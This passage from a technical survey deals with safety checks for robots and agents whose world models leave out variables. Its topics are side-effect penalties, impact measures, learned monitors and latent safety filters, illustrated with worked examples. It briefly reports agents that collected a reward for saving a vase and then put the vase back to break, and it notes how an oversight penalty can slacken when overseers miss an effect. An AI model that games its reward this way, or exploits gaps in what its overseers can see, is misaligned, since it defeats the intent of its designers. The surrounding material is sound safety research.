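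Fulton and Platzer generate candidates with "verification-preserving model updates", which change a model and its proof together. One update adds a disturbance term, another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and a third learns linear equations of motion from earlier runs. People still have to foresee how a model is likely to be wrong. They also can't add every possibility, because the algorithm needs at least one action that is safe under all the candidates. Under a fourth candidate with a deceleration of 1, stopping would take 200 metres, so neither holding speed nor braking would be safe at 150 metres.

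The more recent *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a whole family of models at once, using unknown functions with adjustable bounds. The safety proof is finished before the machine starts, and the controller tightens the bounds as data arrive. For the car, this could replace the three fixed values of $B$ with a range. The true value would still have to lie in that range, and the models would still omit the lorry.

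### Tests in simulation

Fulton and Platzer tested their algorithm on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. An unknown factor multiplied the effect of each acceleration command. The factor stayed constant within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the algorithm had no crashes, while their earlier single-model method had 204. The algorithm also earned more reward. In the second experiment, a car crossed an intersection with another car in it and then approached a crosswalk, where a pedestrian might stay on the pavement or step into the road. The algorithm restored the full set of candidates at the start of each subtask. This avoids deleting a candidate too soon, at least when the conditions change at a known point.

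The learner did not violate the safety constraints in these experiments. But Fulton and Platzer designed the experiments for the case where the candidate set contains the true model, so the results support the theorem but don't show how often engineers would manage to supply such a set. The experiments also ran in simulators, with monitors that the researchers had translated into Python by hand.

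The experiments also do not involve a hazard that only the harm itself would reveal. An example would be a vehicle at the edge of a frozen lake, with one candidate model in which the ice holds and one in which it breaks. While both candidates remain, the algorithm keeps the vehicle off the ice. Unless the vehicle can measure the ice's thickness, it has no safe way to tell the candidates apart, and it will never cross, even if the ice is sound. If the engineers leave out the candidate in which the ice breaks, the algorithm lets the vehicle drive onto the ice, and the first observation that contradicts the model is the vehicle falling through.

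### Agents that know something may be missing

Could an agent discover what its designers left out? Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that knows it may be unaware of some of its possible actions. They add a special "explore" action to the Markov decision process. It leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. In the flooded room, for instance, exploring might reveal that the controller can close the outlet. Let $D(1,t)$ be the probability that the $t$-th attempt succeeds when one action is missing and all earlier attempts have failed. Whether the agent can learn to act nearly as well as possible depends on the sum

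$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t)$$

If the sum is infinite, it can. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee it, apart from some special cases. In their simplest example the probability is $1/(t+1)^2$, so the chance of still having found nothing after $t$ attempts is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

This is 55% after 10 attempts and 50.5% after 100, and it never falls below one half, even though the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward it would bring. If each attempt instead has a constant 1% chance of finding the action, the chance of having found nothing after 500 attempts is under 1%. A constant chance is realistic when the agent tries random combinations from a finite, well-understood set of controls, as in learning to fly a helicopter.

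The sum of the discovery probabilities also determines how long learning takes. The agent explores each state until this sum reaches $\ln(4N/\delta)$, where $N$ is an upper bound on the number of states. This keeps the probability of missing an existing action in that state to at most $\delta/4N$. With 10 states, $\delta = 0.05$ and a 1% chance of discovery per attempt, the agent needs 669 attempts in each state. The total learning time is polynomial if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, but exponential if it grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm.

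These results are of limited help for a safety check because the agent has to know the discovery probabilities in advance, and these are hard to know for something nobody has thought of. Halpern and colleagues also regard missing states as a minor difficulty, since an agent that reaches a new state can add it to its list. But the agent can do this only if it recognizes that the state is new, and the self-driving car that splashed a pedestrian could not recognize this.

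*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that starts out unaware of some state variables and some actions. An expert watches and, when the agent is doing badly enough, points out an action that would have been better. Suppose the expert recommends a drug for one patient and advises against it for another, and the two patients look identical to the agent. Since the expert is always right, the agent concludes that it is missing a variable and asks which one differs between the patients. If the expert names a gene that makes the drug harmful, the agent has found what this report earlier called an omission. The agent also asks for help when no function of its known variables can explain the rewards it has received.

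Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy eventually drops to the expert's tolerance or below. They assume that the expert knows the true decision process, is truthful and never makes a mistake. They also assume that changing any one variable alone sometimes changes which action is best, and that at least one best policy always brings an episode to an end.

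In one test, a robot that had to fetch coffee for its owner began with only one of six variables (whether the owner had coffee) and one of four actions (moving). It soon learned the best policy. A factory problem with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action gave similar results. But when the expert was more tolerant, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could take an umbrella, because staying dry added little reward. An expert who judges a self-driving car by its journey times might likewise never mention puddles. The method can reveal a missing variable only if the expert knows about it and leaving it out reduces the reward enough to provoke a correction.

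### Monitors learned from data

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of many candidates to probabilities. Its monitor estimates the risk that a system will violate its specification within a given horizon, using noisy observations such as an aircraft's camera images of vehicles near a runway. Like the robust shields described earlier, it uses a range for each transition probability and assumes the worst case. The ranges start almost as wide as possible and narrow as simulated runs accumulate. Extra sampling concentrates on situations where the highest and lowest risks allowed by the ranges are still far apart.

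The researchers compared their monitor with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities and makes the best estimate the observations allow. In a test with two robots, a monitor built on single best estimates of the probabilities understated the risk in almost half of the cases, while their monitor, which uses ranges, almost always overstated it. The difference was greatest in rarely visited situations, where the ranges stay wide and keep the monitor cautious, while a single estimate from a handful of runs may be far too low. On the two largest airport problems, however, one set of runs did not finish within 12 hours, and in the other every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's.

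The ranges converge to the true probabilities only if the learned model has the same states as the real system. Skurka and colleagues also tested "coarse" versions of some problems, withholding some variables from the learner. In the coarse version of a snakes-and-ladders game, the monitor substantially underestimated some risks, and at some alarm thresholds it missed more of the dangerous runs than the ideal monitor did. Regression, which learned to predict risk directly from the data, did much worse on this version.

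More data may not correct such an understatement. Let a vehicle skid on 2% of its turns on a dry road and 40% on a wet one, with the road wet a tenth of the time. A model without a variable for the road surface mixes the two:

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.058$$

As the runs accumulate, the monitor's range narrows toward 5.8%, which is about a seventh of the true risk on a wet road.

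## A robot pushing a box over a rug: side effects missing from the model

A vehicle's records show when it skids, so an engineer may notice that skids cluster on wet days, but other missing variables leave no such record. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model covers everything the job requires: where the robot is, whether it is pushing the box, how each action changes these, and how long each action takes. The model omits the effect of pushing a box over a rug, so the robot takes the shortest route, which crosses a rug, and leaves the rug dirty.

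Suppose the route over the rug takes 20 steps and the quickest way around it takes 23. The model's only penalty is one unit of time per step, so any correct planner chooses the route over the rug. Better timing data or a faster computer would not change the plan. A predictive safety check that used this model would pass both routes, because their predicted outcomes differ only in duration. The owner of the house would gladly wait three more steps to keep the rug clean, but the model doesn't include that preference.

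The engineers could not easily have accounted for this side effect in advance. Saisubramanian and colleagues write the probability of a side effect as $N(\zeta, E)$, where $\zeta$ is the robot's sequence of states and actions and $E$ is the environment. The same sequence is harmless in a house without rugs. The size of the penalty also depends on the owner, since some people mind a dirty rug more than others.

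### Seven properties of side effects

In their earlier paper on the puddle and the vacuum cleaners, Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Range | The dirty rug |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | mild |
| Reversibility | reversible or irreversible | irreversible for the robot, though a person can clean the rug |
| Avoidability | avoidable or unavoidable | avoidable, unless the rug covers the whole floor |
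| Frequency | common or rare | common, if the robot repeats the job |
| Stochasticity | certain or a matter of chance | certain whenever the box crosses the rug |
| Observability | full, partial or none | none for the robot |
| Exclusivity | whether it stops the agent from finishing its task | it doesn't |

Whether the robot could discover the problem alone depends on whether it can sense the side effect (observability) and whether the side effect interferes with its task (exclusivity). If the rug bunched up and jammed the box, the robot would fail at its task and somebody would look for the reason. Dirt doesn't slow the box down, and this robot has no sensor for it, so the robot wouldn't notice it. Severity limits the choice of remedy. The 2022 paper covers only side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, so the robot can keep working while people correct it.

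### A penalty learned from feedback

One remedy in that paper leaves the robot's model of its task alone and adds a second reward function, which holds the penalty for side effects. The task has priority. The owner sets a *slack* $\delta$, the amount of expected task reward that the robot may give up, and within that limit the robot looks for the policy with the smallest expected penalty. Once the harmful actions are known, an algorithm can calculate the least slack that avoids them all. It solves the task twice, the second time with the harmful actions disabled, and takes the difference between the two values from the starting state $s_0$:

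$$\delta = \left|\,V^*(s_0) - \hat{V}^*(s_0)\,\right|$$

For the two routes above, this gives $|-20 - (-23)| = 3$ steps. If the rug covers the whole floor, the second problem has no solution and the owner has to choose a slack. In the paper's tests, the slack needed was typically within 15% of the task's cost.

To learn the penalty, the robot gathers feedback, fits a regression model that generalizes the feedback to new situations, and plans again. Saisubramanian and colleagues compare several kinds of feedback. A person can state the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions, approve or disapprove them, correct the robot while it works, or demonstrate the whole task. The robot can also explore alone in a simulator that outputs penalties.

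The tests of these methods used five box-pushing layouts, each a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Pushing the box over one type of surface brought a penalty of 10, and over another, 5. A second set of tests used the puddle example. A car could drive at low speed for a cost of 2 per move or at high speed for 1, and splashing at high speed brought a penalty of 10 near a pedestrian and 5 elsewhere. Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random questions and strict approval reduced the penalty substantially with 500 samples. Demonstrations did not always work, even when there were many, because they gave no information about places the demonstrator never went.

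In these tests, the robot's state included the type of surface under it but not whether the rug was clean. The model therefore needed to include only something that predicted the harm, rather than the harm itself.

The researchers then removed the surface type from the data, leaving only whether the robot was pushing the box. Learning suffered, because the robot now received conflicting feedback about what looked like the same action. To see why, suppose that a fifth of the pushes people comment on take place on the rug, with a penalty of 10 each. Like the monitor that mixed wet and dry roads, the regression assigns the average, 2, to every push. The predicted penalties for the two routes are then

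$$20 \times 2 = 40 \quad \text{over the rug}, \qquad 23 \times 2 = 46 \quad \text{around it}$$

If four of the 20 steps cross the rug, the true penalty is 40 for crossing it and 0 for avoiding it. The learned penalty further favors crossing the rug. The car had the same problem when its data recorded speed but not puddles or pedestrians.

Later work has made learning from feedback more efficient. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an agent that chooses the type of feedback expected to be most informative about the penalty. It addresses side effects that occur because the reward function is incomplete, even though the state already has the right features.

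### Asking which features may change

By the time a person corrects a robot, the rug may already be dirty. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) has the robot ask beforehand. The paper describes the world as a list of features, such as the position of each box and the cleanliness of each carpet, and sorts them into three sets. The robot may change the free features and must not change the locked ones. It treats the rest, which are unknown, as locked until the user says otherwise.

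In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest path crosses a carpet. Two slower paths each require moving a different box and opening the same door, and a fourth goes around the boxes but still needs the door. The robot shouldn't ask about a third box and a second door elsewhere, since no answer would lead it to touch them. The algorithm finds the features worth asking about by planning repeatedly. It first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change, and records that the best path dirties the carpet. Then it treats the carpet as locked, plans again, and records the door and the first box, continuing until no new features turn up. This leaves four relevant features with 16 combinations of locked and free, of which the algorithm can skip 11.

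If the robot may ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, the most it could lose compared with having asked a better question. Suppose it already has permission to open the door and may ask about one more feature. The path around the boxes takes 18 steps, crossing the carpet would take 10, moving the first box would take 14, and moving the second would take 15. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user would have allowed it to move only the first box, and the regret is $18 - 14 = 4$ steps. If it asks about either box, the worst case is that the user would have allowed it only to cross the carpet, and the regret is $18 - 10 = 8$ steps, so it should ask about the carpet.

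Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulated navigation tasks, where it found the best question faster than a more exhaustive search and produced better questions than the best known heuristic. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, handles the case where no path is known to be safe. The agent finds a safe policy, or proves that none exists, while asking about as few side effects as possible.

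Treating unknown features as locked guards well against an incomplete specification, because the user doesn't have to remember to forbid anything, but it doesn't help when the model itself is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has the complete decision process and lacks only knowledge of the user's wishes. A robot with no carpet in its list of features can't lock the carpet or ask about it, so it will plan the 10-step path. The expert in Innes and Lascarides' method could name a new variable, but the user in Zhang and colleagues' method only answers questions about features on the list.

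### Changing the room

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, leave the robot as it is and alter its surroundings. The robot plans its task and shows a person some sample runs. The person works out what damage the runs would do and picks a modification $\omega$ with the greatest utility:

$$U(\omega) = \big(N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}\big) - C(\omega)$$

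Here $N$ is the penalty for side effects and $C$ is the cost of the modification. The robot then plans again in the altered room. If it can no longer finish its task within the slack, or the damage hasn't decreased, the person undoes the change and tries another. In the paper's box-pushing task, dirtying the rug carries a penalty of 5, a protective sheet costs 0.2 per square of rug, and removing the rug costs 0.4 per square. For a rug of 12 squares, the sheet has a utility of $5 - 2.4 = 2.6$ and removing the rug has a utility of $5 - 4.8 = 0.2$, so the person should buy the sheet.

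Covering the rug with a sheet doesn't change the robot's plan. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that a modification leaves the policy unchanged if it alters only features the policy doesn't depend on. The omission that caused the damage therefore also makes it easy to prevent, because a robot without a rug in its model follows the same path whether the rug is bare, covered or gone.

A simulated person could choose from 24 modifications and, after watching at most five runs, found one that prevented the side effects and kept the robot's path. Considering only three varied options worked about as well as considering all 24 and halved the number that had to be tried. A robot that learned from 500 pieces of feedback did worse because its state did not include the rug. The researchers also analysed 180 survey responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. About 74% of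 respondents were willing to lay a protective sheet for the robot, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it. For the car, 92.5% would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the speed, though this arguably extends the car's own model more than it changes the road.

Shaping the environment works even when the robot's model can't represent the harm, because a person supplies the knowledge of it. That person has to foresee or notice the damage and control the place where the robot works. For example, a homeowner can cover a rug, but a car's owner can't drain every puddle in town. In the 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn that permanent changes to the environment may hinder later tasks or introduce new side effects.

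### Penalising change without listing harms

All these remedies need someone who knows about the rug. An *impact measure* is a penalty for changing the world in general, so nobody has to list the harms. The two best-known ones date from 2018 to 2020. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the reward

$$r_t - \beta\, d(s_t;\, s'_t)$$

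where $r_t$ is the reward for the task, $s_t$ is the state that the latest action led to, and $s'_t$ is a *baseline* state for comparison. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent every irreversible change, including those made by other people. In a small simulated sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before the customer could eat it. An inaction baseline instead uses the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Some agents with the inaction baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would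 have broken without them. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for only the latest step. To catch delayed effects, they run both situations forward with the agent inactive and compare the results.

To measure deviation, they ask which states the agent can still reach. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest version this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from $x$ to $y$. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states:

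$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Take a house with a hall and a kitchen, joined by a route over the rug and a longer one around it. The robot can dirty the rug but can't clean it. There are four states: the robot in either room, with the rug clean or dirty. From the hall with a clean rug, the robot can reach all four. After crossing the rug it can reach only the two with a dirty rug, so

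$$d_{RR} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0 + 0}{4} = 0.5$$

The longer route keeps all four states reachable and has a penalty of zero. With $\beta = 10$, the total is $20 + 10 \times 0.5 = 25$ for crossing the rug and 23 for going around, so the robot goes around even though nobody specified that dirty rugs are bad.

In a third test, the quickest route to the goal required pushing a box into a corner from which the agent couldn't retrieve it. Agents took this route when given a cruder penalty that depended only on whether the baseline state was still reachable. Agents penalized using relative reachability avoided it, and with the stepwise baseline they did well in all three tests. The tests used a perfect simulator to work out what inaction would have led to, and computed reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. Inaction is also a poor baseline when doing nothing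 is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of driving on a winding road, where the car would crash if the driver did nothing, so spilling coffee would incur no penalty relative to that baseline.

### Attainable utility and SafeLife

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) replaces reachable states with arbitrary goals. Its premise is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, which the designers failed to write down. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, subtract $\lambda P(a)$ from the task reward for each action $a$, where

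$$P(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| V_i(a) - V_i(\varnothing) \big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals, $V_i(a)$ is the largest discounted reward the agent could collect for goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ now, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

In the house, let one auxiliary goal pay 1 for every step the robot spends in the hall, and another pay 1 for every step the rug is clean. The discount factor is 0.9, and each route counts as a single action. If the robot stays in the hall, either goal is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. If it crosses the rug, the first goal is worth 9.1, since the robot can come straight back, and the second is worth only 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the penalties are

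$$\frac{0.9 + 9}{2} = 4.95 \quad \text{over the rug}, \qquad \frac{0.9 + 0}{2} = 0.45 \quad \text{around it}$$

Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a set of environments that *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced as a benchmark for work on side effects. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green patterns represent things people would like to keep, but the reward ignores them. They are fragile, and damage to them can spread. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have evolved without the agent.

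Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal, which they did not design by hand. They had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. They then compared the resulting agent with a standard learning agent that had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
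|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A naive penalty on every difference from the starting state protected the green cells better than attainable utility preservation did in two of the three static tasks, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the naive agent usually earned nothing. Attainable utility preservation gave the agent more freedom because it allows changes the agent could easily undo, such as moving a crate.

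The method was sensitive to its settings. Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. Compressing the observations into more numbers also tended to increase side effects, probably because the resulting goals were harder to learn.

### Features that leave no trace

The SafeLife experiments show that an impact measure can make up for an incomplete specification by protecting things that nobody listed. They don't test whether it can prevent a harm that is absent from the agent's description of the world. The green cells were missing only from the reward, and the agent learned both its auxiliary goal and its policy from observations that included them.

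Without the rug, the model of the house has only two states: robot in the hall and robot in the kitchen. Both are reachable whichever route the robot takes, so relative reachability gives both routes a penalty of zero. Attainable utility gives the two routes equal penalties, because they end in the same represented state and every auxiliary goal assigns that state a single value. Adding more auxiliary goals would not change this. The robot therefore takes the 20-step route over the rug.

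In their 2020 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that impact measures assume an adequate state representation. For this reason, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines a side effect as a change in the real world, and notes that an inaccurate model may fail to predict it. Box-pushing tests in a 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues also suggest that the model's accuracy matters. The researchers adapted relative reachability to use a model of the side effects. The adapted method did poorly with a model learned from feedback, but with a perfect model it sometimes performed nearly as well as an agent that knew every penalty.

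Defenders of impact measures can answer that harms are rarely so isolated. Turner and colleagues suspect that the values of different goals are strongly correlated, so an action that ruins the world for one goal tends to ruin it for many. This would explain why one arbitrary goal was enough in SafeLife, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports the same result. The argument can extend to things the agent doesn't represent. Suppose a factory robot cracks a conveyor belt that is not in its state, and boxes, which are in its state, stop arriving. If the robot's values come from experience in which this happened, they will be lower for the action that cracks the belt, and the penalty will discourage that action. This works only if the harm affects something the agent represents and the agent met the consequences in training. A cracked belt may satisfy both conditions,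 but a dirty rug satisfies neither because it affects nothing in the robot's state. Turner and colleagues note that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

In the house, no value of $\lambda$ makes the robot prefer the longer route, because the penalties for the two routes are equal. Raising $\lambda$ could help in other cases if an agent that changes less of what it represents also changes less of everything else. In SafeLife, a moderate increase made the agent more cautious, but a larger one made it stop moving altogether.

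Other researchers have tried to choose better goals to preserve. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward the agent for staying able to complete tasks it might receive later. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues object that an agent's own abilities are the wrong thing to protect, and explicitly include the effects on others. The rug example supports this objection, because a clean rug matters only to its owner. Their agents, tested in grid worlds, still need a model that includes the effect on the other person.

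A recent version for language-model agents drops the requirement that one agent's state contain everything. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple safety tests. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. After each action the system updates the weight of the penalty:

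$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss just observed, $\alpha$ is the tolerated average loss and $\eta$ is the step size. In tests on software repairs and text-based games, the rate of violations closely matched the chosen target. Several overseers together may consider more of the world than one agent does. But an effect that changes none of their scores adds nothing to the penalty. If nobody records it as a loss either, $\ell_t$ is zero and the weight of the penalty falls.

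## Robot arms with world models learned from camera images

The engineers who modelled the box-pushing robot chose its state variables, so they could have noticed from the list that the rug was missing. For some tasks, nobody can write such a list. A robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets would need variables for the folds of the bag and the position of every sweet, and equations for how they all move. Some researchers instead train a world model on camera images and run the safety check on its latent state. The check can then cover harms that nobody could describe in equations, but nobody chooses what the latent state contains, and it is hard to find out afterwards.

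### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a *latent safety filter* for a robot arm that must handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. An *encoder* compresses the current camera images into a latent state $z$. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from $z$ and an action $a$. A *failure classifier* maps a latent state to a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state counts as a failure. The researchers trained the classifier on images they had labelled by hand, so these labels serve as the specification.

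The classifier alone would raise the alarm too late, because a bag that someone has yanked upwards may be certain to spill before the first sweet falls out. The filter therefore uses a *safety value*, which is the margin at the worst point on the best available path:

$$V(z_t) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{s \ge t}\ \ell(z_s)$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over the policies that the robot could follow from time $t$ onwards. If $V$ is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The safety value also satisfies a one-step equation, in which $z'$ is the predicted next state:

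$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}$$

Solving this exactly is impractical for a latent state of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm approximates the solution using the dynamics model's predictions, without moving the real arm. It also produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest safety value.

Before the arm carries out an action, the filter predicts the next state and computes its safety value. The action goes ahead if the value is above a threshold; otherwise the fallback policy takes over. Suppose a slow lift and a sharp pull both lead to states with a margin of 0.5. After the slow lift, the margin on the best path never drops below 0.4. After the sharp pull, it falls to −0.2 even on the best path, because the sweets are already sliding. Nakamura and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 on the arm, which would permit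 the slow lift and override the sharp pull.

In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when two blocks had fallen over, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. For the real arm, the researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 in which sweets spilled. They then tested the arm with a deliberately poor policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet spilled.

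The filter worked just as well with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. But it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer, papery bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder mapped M&M's and Skittles bags to similar latent states, while the dynamics model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They note that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict. Gaps in the training data can also make the filter too cautious. In another test, a simulated car's world model had learned only from driving straight and turning left, so the filter rejected states from which the car could have escaped by turning right.

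### Wax on a hotplate and rice in a bottle

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested latent safety filters on harms that camera images don't show or show too late.

In the first task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from heating above 72 °C. The arm's ordinary policy left the pan in place, so the filter had to lift it in time. One filter used only a colour camera, and the other also used an infrared camera, whose images show temperature. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to prevent overheating 85% of the time.

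The specification was correct, because the failure labels came from infrared images, which showed when the wax was too hot. But a colour image gives only rough clues to temperature, such as whether some of the wax has melted. If two pans at 65 °C and 75 °C look the same, they have the same latent state, and no classifier of that state can tell them apart. Kim and colleagues call this an *estimation gap*, meaning that the observations don't determine whether the robot is violating the constraint at that moment. The omission comes from a missing variable, as in the earlier examples of the slippery road and the rug, but here the encoder's training data determined which variables were included.

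The gap made the fallback policy worse, as well as the forecast. On average, the camera-only filter intervened when the wax had an infrared brightness of 0.59, well below the 0.75 that counted as overheating, although the timing varied widely. But the fallback policy then usually left the pan on the hotplate. It had learned from the same world model, which in one test sequence wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to a failure.

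The same researchers isolated the problem in a simulation. A vehicle starts on a hot patch and has to leave before it overheats. In the colour images, burn marks appear only after it has left the patch. The filter learned to accelerate off the patch when it had infrared images, but without them it learned to stay on the patch, where the vehicle overheats but no colour image shows a failure.

In the second hardware task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and had to avoid spilling more than five grains. A colour image shows a spill clearly once it has happened but doesn't show whether the bottle is full. This creates a *prediction gap*, in which the robot can't reliably forecast a failure that it can recognize once it occurs.

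Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle and nothing to stop the arm from pouring. Before each motion of about one second, a world model predicted the chance of a spill. For more than half of the motions that caused a spill, the camera-only model predicted a chance below 20%. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once. Not knowing whether the bottle was full would not by itself justify such low predictions. Half of the training runs used an empty bottle, so at an angle where a full bottle is sure to spill, the chance of a spill would be 50% given no other information.

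### Why plain accuracy hid the problem

Could engineers find an estimation gap before they deploy the robot? Kim and colleagues propose measuring how much an image reveals about the safety label. Let $X$ be the image and $Y$ the label, safe or unsafe. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label without the image, and $H(Y \mid X)$ measures the uncertainty that remains with it. The difference is the *mutual information* $I(Y;X)$, and dividing by $H(Y)$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

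$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

A score of 0 means the image contains no information about safety, and 1 means it fully determines the safety label. To estimate the score, the researchers train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measure how well its predicted probabilities fit the labels in runs it has not trained on. This estimate is a lower bound, since a better classifier might extract more information.

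| Wax task | Colour camera | Infrared camera | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized mutual information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.6% | 98.3% | 98.8% |

An accuracy of 87% is less impressive than it looks because the wax is safe most of the time. In a related test on the same task, 90% of the outcomes were safe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have been 90% accurate. With 10% failures, the uncertainty about the label is 0.47 bits, and a constant answer removes none of it, so its mutual information with the label would be zero. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, would be 50% for such a classifier. By that measure, the colour camera was not much better than chance.

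Mutual information with the current label doesn't reveal prediction gaps. In the rice task the colour camera scored 0.962, because a spill is easy to recognize afterwards. Kim and colleagues therefore had each model predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predicted safety outcomes with the real ones. The overall scores were again high. On F1, a standard measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, the camera-only model scored 0.988 and the model with touch 0.991. The difference was clear only in cases where the two models disagreed, in which the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

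Both diagnostics compare predictions with failure labels, so they need an independent way to detect the harm. The infrared camera provided one for the wax. Engineers who had not thought about temperature would have had no labels to test against.

### Remedies and their cost

The obvious remedy is to add the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues also looked for remedies that would work on a robot deployed with only a colour camera.

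For the wax, they trained a world model that receives colour images but has to reconstruct the infrared images too. This could not add information to the colour images, and the encoder's mutual-information score stayed low, at 0.15. But the model became much better at predicting how actions affect safety, and the new fallback policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, the new filter often lifted the pan much earlier than necessary. It intervened at an average brightness of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.21, whereas the filter with an infrared camera intervened at an average of 0.70, close to the limit of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

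For the rice, they left the world model alone and changed the filter's threshold by *conformal calibration*, a method that uses past examples to set a threshold with a chosen error rate. They recorded 50 spills and noted the probability of a spill that the model had predicted before each one. The sixth-lowest of these probabilities became the threshold, and the arm stopped whenever a prediction reached it. If a new spill comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most

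$$\frac{6}{51} \approx 0.118$$

which is just within the target of 12%.

Because the camera-only model had assigned such low probabilities to real spills, its threshold had to be 2%. The model with touch needed a threshold of 24%. Each filter then ran in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| Filter | Full bottle: arm poured | Empty bottle: arm poured |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
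| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters let through roughly the intended share of spills, but the camera-only filter also prevented harmless pours from an empty bottle 82% of the time.

### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

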